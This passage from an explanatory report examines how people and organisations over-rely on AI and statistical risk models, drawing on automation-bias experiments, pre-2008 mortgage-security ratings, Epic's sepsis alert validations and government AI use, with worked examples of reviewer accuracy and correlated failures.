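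To identify errors, researchers need to know which advice was right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people with some university education from the earlier survey in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a follow-up to the aircraft study. They used only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide. They counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to switch when the AI was right as algorithm aversion.

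When the AI was wrong, members of the public followed its advice an estimated 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for age, skill at the task and other differences. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets also answered three years later, when AI was more familiar.

The study reports much more algorithm aversion, in 45.1% of all rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. Those figures are probably too high. If 702 people each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 45% of them, there would be about 1,580 rounds with advice. The researchers analysed 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting good advice.

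Even an accurate count of how often people follow bad advice would not prove that they are biased. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person has no way to check it, the best policy is to follow it every time, which still leads to a wrong answer one time in ten.

### Why a human in the loop may not help

"Keep a human in the loop" is common advice for any important use of AI. To see what it requires, suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and a reviewer then reverses any answer that looks wrong.

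| Reviewer | Wrong answers fixed (of 10) | Right answers spoiled (of 90) | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Reverses 20 answers at random | 2 | 18 | 74 |
| Finds most mistakes but is too suspicious | 8 | 9 | 89 |
| Finds half the mistakes with few false alarms | 5 | 1 | 94 |

The suspicious reviewer catches eight of the ten mistakes but still makes the results slightly worse. To improve them, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. A person who improved an AI's answers in 2023 could therefore, with the same skill, make a better AI's answers worse in 2026.

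The table gives all mistakes equal weight. If overlooking a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, the suspicious reviewer might be worth having, but only if the reviewer catches the dangerous mistakes. Nobody could fill in the table for a ranking of distant catastrophes, because nobody knows which of the AI's answers are wrong.

### Learning to judge advice without feedback

People normally learn when to trust an adviser by seeing how the advice turns out. Estimates of distant risks bring no such feedback, and without it people tend to judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports an experiment that varied advisers' accuracy separately from how often they agreed with the participant. When participants received no feedback, their stated trust in an adviser depended on agreement but not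 on accuracy. Accuracy still affected how much the advice changed participants' confidence in their answers.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three experiments with AI advice and also found that people relied on their agreement with a model when they had no information about its performance. This effect changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy.

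It is reasonable to treat agreement between a person and a model as evidence that their answer is right, but the evidence is weaker if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time, because both are right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question but are still right only 70% of the time.

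Real people and models are somewhere between those extremes. On Metaculus questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, Spiro found that people and models tended to overestimate most on the same subjects. The correlation was 0.87, but it was based on only five categories and narrowly missed statistical significance. Models probably learned some of these tendencies from human writing. A funder who already thinks AI is the greatest danger may therefore trust a model that agrees, and a sceptic may dismiss the same answer, without either learning much about the risk.

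Spiro also looked for signs that AI advice had already changed forecasters' views. On 179 questions open before and after ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' answers, but its movement towards the truth explained this. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that AI advice had no effect. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and may copy AI less than most people.

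### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy for overreliance is to make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) calls designs that do this *cognitive forcing functions*. They include asking people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, delaying the recommendation, and showing it only on request. The study found that they reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations of the AI's advice did, and that they worked best for people who enjoy demanding thought. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An organisation that chose its software by user satisfaction would therefore probably drop them.

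People can still rely too much on AI advice when they make their own judgement first. Participants in the aircraft experiments always answered before receiving advice, yet members of the public followed wrong AI advice in about 18% of the easier rounds where the advice was wrong. In the experiment with 69 people, those who saw two AI recommendations after making a first forecast gave their own forecast a weight of only 0.35 and the two recommendations a combined weight of 0.65.

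Giving people more information about the AI has worked less well:

- **A simpler model.** In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.
- **Details about the system.** Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, tested four kinds of information on 175 adults, and all four increased trust in the recommendations. People followed wrong recommendations on tasks they usually got right alone, even when they could see that the system wasn't confident.
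- **Accuracy figures.** *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) told some of its 377 participants how the AI's model was trained and how often it was right, and told the rest nothing. The same patterns in how people changed their beliefs appeared in both groups.
- **A chance to correct the system.** *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) found that people who gave a system feedback on questions with right answers trusted it less afterwards, whether or not it had improved.

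The West Point cadets are a partial exception. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6% when testing was still under way. The comparison group's rate was nearly the same in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Some people can evidently take account of how well a system has been tested.

For a funder, the simplest remedy is to write down a ranking, with reasons, before consulting a model. This will show what the advice changed, though not who is right. Without the earlier ranking, the funder might not notice that the model had changed anything. If engineered pandemics move from fourth place to first, the funder can ask which probability or death toll caused the move and look for evidence on that number.

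## Mortgage ratings, sepsis alerts and government use: organisations that rely on risk models

Participants in the experiments on AI advice each decided alone whether to follow it. In an organisation, one team's estimate becomes another team's input, and rules or contracts may oblige people to use it. An organisation can therefore rely too heavily on a model even if nobody in it is especially prone to automation bias. This happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when investors relied on model-based ratings of mortgage securities, and later in hospitals that installed an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In both cases researchers could compare the predictions with what happened. Governments have also begun to use AI to identify and forecast risks, but have published much less about the results.

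### How pooling made risky loans look safe

Credit ratings rank investments by the risk that they won't pay what they promise. The top grade, triple-A, is for investments that should almost never fail to pay, so awarding it means judging how likely a rare loss is.

Banks created mortgage securities by *pooling* many home loans and selling claims on the repayments. *Senior* investors were paid first, while *junior* investors took the first losses in return for higher interest.

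Suppose a pool contains two loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. The junior investor loses money if either loan defaults, and the senior investor loses money only if both do.

| | Chance that the junior investor loses | Chance that the senior investor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults are independent | 19% | 1% |
| Both loans always fail together | 10% | 10% |

The average loss on the whole pool is the same in both rows, but the senior claim is ten times riskier in the second. If the correlation between the defaults is *r*, the chance that both loans default is 0.01 + 0.09*r*. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the senior investor's risk, to 1.9%.

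The assumption matters more in larger pools. Suppose there are ten loans and the senior investor loses money if at least five default. If each loan has an independent 10% chance of default, the senior investor's risk of loss is about 0.16%. Now suppose each loan has a 5% chance of default in normal times and a 55% chance in a housing slump, and that slumps occur one time in ten. Each loan still defaults 10% of the time on average, but the senior investor's risk rises to 7.4%. An analyst with records only from normal times would estimate that risk at 0.006%, which is more than a thousand times too low.

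Banks then pooled lower-rated claims from many mortgage securities into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which they also divided into senior and junior claims. *The CDO Machine*, by the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, compares independent defaults to coin flips and the defaults in these pools to mould in a sliced loaf, where if one slice is mouldy, others probably are too.

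### What the ratings implied and what happened

Moody's, one of the three leading rating agencies, acknowledged that it couldn't measure these correlations without meaningful records of defaults, so it asked its analysts for their judgement instead. Gary Witt, a former managing director, said the analysts "made them up". A later version of the model did use data, but it came from years of rising house prices and very few missed payments.

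| Assumption or prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In 2006 Moody's gave $869 billion of mortgage securities its triple-A rating | 83% later lost that rating |
| Moody's assumed that mortgage securities were less closely correlated than securities backed by car loans or credit cards | They failed at about the same time, and Moody's adopted a correlation two to three times higher |
| A unit of the insurer AIG was almost certain that the safest parts of the CDOs it insured would cause no final losses | Their market value fell, AIG couldn't meet its obligations, and the government rescued it |

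The figures in the first row come from the inquiry's chairman, as quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. When he spoke, only four American corporations had a triple-A rating from Moody's.

AIG's mistake was partly that it defined its risk as final losses. Even a correct prediction of those losses wouldn't have saved it, because its contracts required it to hand over collateral as soon as values fell, and it had set nothing aside for that.

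A security can also be downgraded without losing investors much money. *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018), from the American economics research organisation NBER, summarises a study by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig of mortgage securities from 8,615 deals. By the end of 2013, triple-A securities issued between 2006 and 2008 had lost about 2.3% of their promised payments. Three quarters of all the triple-A securities had lost practically nothing. Speculative-grade securities, a small part of the market, had lost more than half.

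The ratings put ordinary mortgage securities in roughly the right order, though Ospina and Uhlig found that many rated A or below should have been rated lower. Their data don't cover CDOs, where the correlation assumptions did more damage. The ratings seem to have failed worst when they compared unlike things, such as a triple-A CDO and a US government bond, which had the same grade. Similarly, a method that can rank several pandemics correctly may still be wrong when it ranks pandemics against nuclear war.

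The low losses do not easily explain the size of the crisis, which suggests that reliance on the ratings did some of the harm. According to HousingWire, a Senate inquiry concluded that the mass downgrades triggered the collapse of the markets for these securities. Even a justified correction can start a panic when so many investors depend on one source of judgement.

### Model error, incentives and reliance

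A better model might not have fixed the ratings, because the agencies had reasons to prefer the one they had. The banks that created the securities chose the agency and paid for the ratings, and they could sell more of each pool as triple-A if the agency assumed a lower correlation. Moody's therefore had a commercial reason to assume a low correlation, and it had no default records that could prove the assumption wrong.

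Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a team at Moody's, testified that he managed to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The bank got its two triple-A ratings anyway by going to another agency. Mark Froeba, another former executive, said that Moody's ratings stayed accurate for products where it faced no competition. That would suggest that incentives made its other ratings less accurate, though the products without competition may also have been easier to rate.

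Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis 2009*, give the models more of the blame. They found that securities rated only by Standard & Poor's were more likely to be downgraded later, which suggests that some banks shopped around for a generous agency. But more than 80% of the securities had ratings from two or three agencies, which gave banks less opportunity to do this. They say one of the main causes of the crisis was overreliance on statistical models that did not account for how a weak economy makes defaults rise together, though they call their evidence for this anecdotal.

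Investors also erred by not checking the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that they relied on them "often blindly". Rules obliged some investors to use ratings, and regulators tied banks' capital requirements to ratings. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

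The agencies also took their own earlier ratings of mortgage securities as given when they rated CDOs. The team that rated CDOs never examined the underlying loans, so any error in the first rating carried over into the second.

Much of this was sensible for each person involved. A rating was cheaper than an investigation, and a manager who followed it could cite the rules as justification. But everyone who relied on an agency's rating repeated its mistakes. Something similar could happen if many funders consulted the same few language models, whose errors are also correlated. The commission held the people in charge responsible, not "computer models gone haywire", though it found that models had replaced judgement "in too many instances".

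Estimates of catastrophic risk often depend on the same kind of assumption about whether failures are independent. If a laboratory has three safeguards and each fails 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent. If every failure comes from a shared cause that disables all three, such as an earthquake or a budget cut, they fail together 10% of the time, which is 100 times as often.

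### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient records to American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic had built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about its accuracy.

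*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's *area under the curve* (AUC) was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

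Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cite research in which the model's standard alerts caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients and were right 12% of the time. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the Michigan stays. At those rates, 1,000 stays would produce roughly these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 170 |
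| No alert | 47 | 760 |

MedCity News (2021) reported that the sepsis model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients. Staff who receive seven false alarms for every correct one may learn to ignore the alerts. A hospital that has installed the model can therefore assume too readily that it catches sepsis, while nurses and doctors disregard even its correct alerts.

### Why the vendor's figures were so different

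Epic had mostly measured how well its model predicted sepsis as identified from billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that this definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent accuracy could have come from the judgement of the doctors it was supposed to warn.

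Epic replied that hospitals could reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold for doctors and nurses. That is true, but hospitals would then miss more cases, and the AUC wouldn't improve because it already takes every possible threshold into account.

The first version's accuracy also varied by hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC across published tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Hospitals that relied on another hospital's good result could have been badly misled.

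### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new model that addressed several of these criticisms and that hospitals could adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, each of which had adjusted it beforehand. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

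| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new model was better than the old one at every site, and this time the results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But most flagged patients still didn't have sepsis. Alert thresholds also differed between hospitals, so a score of 20 would have set off an alert only in Michigan.

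MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, mainly because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Rarity is an even bigger problem in detecting the early signs of a catastrophe. MetroHealth's model caught 60% of cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the other patients. If a system with the same error rates were used to detect something that affects one case in a thousand, only about one alert in 68 would be correct.

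The test may have counted some false alarms as correct predictions. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert could prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect unlikely. They didn't study whether the alerts saved lives.

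In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version of Epic's sepsis model. A 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's tools put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65. Epic objected that most of the studies had tested its older models (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). The objection is a fair defence of the new version, but hospitals that haven't switched are still using the old one on their patients.

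### What governments have disclosed

Britain's Government Internal Audit Agency gave its auditors a generative AI tool called the Risk Engine in September 2023. An auditor enters an objective, and the tool suggests possible causes, events and consequences. In an invented example, if the objective were paying grants on time, the tool might suggest that poor staff training leads to payments to the wrong people, which costs the department money. The auditor decides which suggestions to use.

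This is modest help, because the tool suggests risks without estimating their probability or ranking them. An auditor can easily discard a bad suggestion. A missing risk is more dangerous, because someone who starts with twenty plausible suggestions may stop looking for more.

The agency reports good feedback from users and says two more government organisations will use the tool, but it gives no measure of accuracy. It could test the tool by asking some auditors to list risks with it and others without it, then checking which lists included the problems that later came to light.

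Official use of AI forecasts is harder to trace. Mantic has answered questions for the British government, but neither the questions nor what officials did with the answers appear to be public. Hürriyet Daily News reports that some private customers already use Mantic's forecasts in trading decisions, and that the company also supplies a large American firm with scenarios for how its industry might be regulated. According to Veniamin Veselovsky of the rival company Preseen, hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers because they act fast when they see a chance of profit. They also find out fairly soon whether a forecast was good.

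The US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters use AI models as guidance, is the best-documented official user. None of these cases shows a government letting an AI system decide the ranking of its long-term risks, but outsiders might not know if one did because so little is disclosed.

### Safeguards that don't need to wait for the outcome

Outside validation has worked best in these cases. Independent researchers found the sepsis model's weaknesses, and Epic's next version corrected several of them. But those researchers could see within days whether a patient had sepsis, and nobody can validate a forecast of extinction by 2100 that way.

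Outsiders can still test a model's assumptions. At Moody's, Witt proposed examining a few CDOs to see whether the correlations assumed for them were consistent with those assumed for the mortgage securities they contained. He could have done this before the crisis, because the check didn't require waiting for defaults. His managers approved, but contractual disagreements stopped him from buying the software he needed. Reviewers of a catastrophe model could ask whether it treats safeguards as independent, and how much the ranking changes if they fail together.

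People can also override a model before any outcome is known, but they need a good reason to do so. Moody's staff manually raised their model's correlation for securities from the same region, then made other technical choices that lowered it. Kolchinsky's refusal shows another weakness, because the bank then found a different agency. A funder who dislikes one AI system's ranking can just as easily try another. Choosing the systems in advance and publishing all their answers would make such switching harder to hide.

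Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse the output. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment postponed them (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator).

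The EU AI Act may do little for rankings of global risks. Advising a funder on which catastrophe to prevent doesn't appear to be on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. Laboratory experiments give little reason to think that being aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI is enough to stop people from following bad advice. The right to override the system is more useful, but someone overseeing a long-term forecast can't learn when to use it because there are no outcomes to learn from.

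Delay also makes it hard to hold named people responsible. The commission placed special responsibility on the leaders of the firms and regulators involved, yet the head of Moody's parent company expressed regret at the hearing without apologising. An official who approves a long-term risk ranking today will probably have retired before anyone can judge it. Organisations can instead hold a named official to account now for things people can already check, such as which evidence the model used, which assumptions matter most and why the official accepted them. This would also partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that officials explain the probabilities they act on.

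A simpler safeguard is to make use of the output optional. At the same hearing, the head of Moody's parent company said he welcomed reducing the use of credit ratings in regulation. Removing rules that require ratings leaves investors free to disagree with them, and this safeguard works however long the outcome takes to become known. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's plan would instead feed conflict forecasts automatically into funding decisions, though officials could correct it after one bad season. A rule that tied a budget to a model's extinction probabilities could misdirect money for decades before anyone discovered the error.
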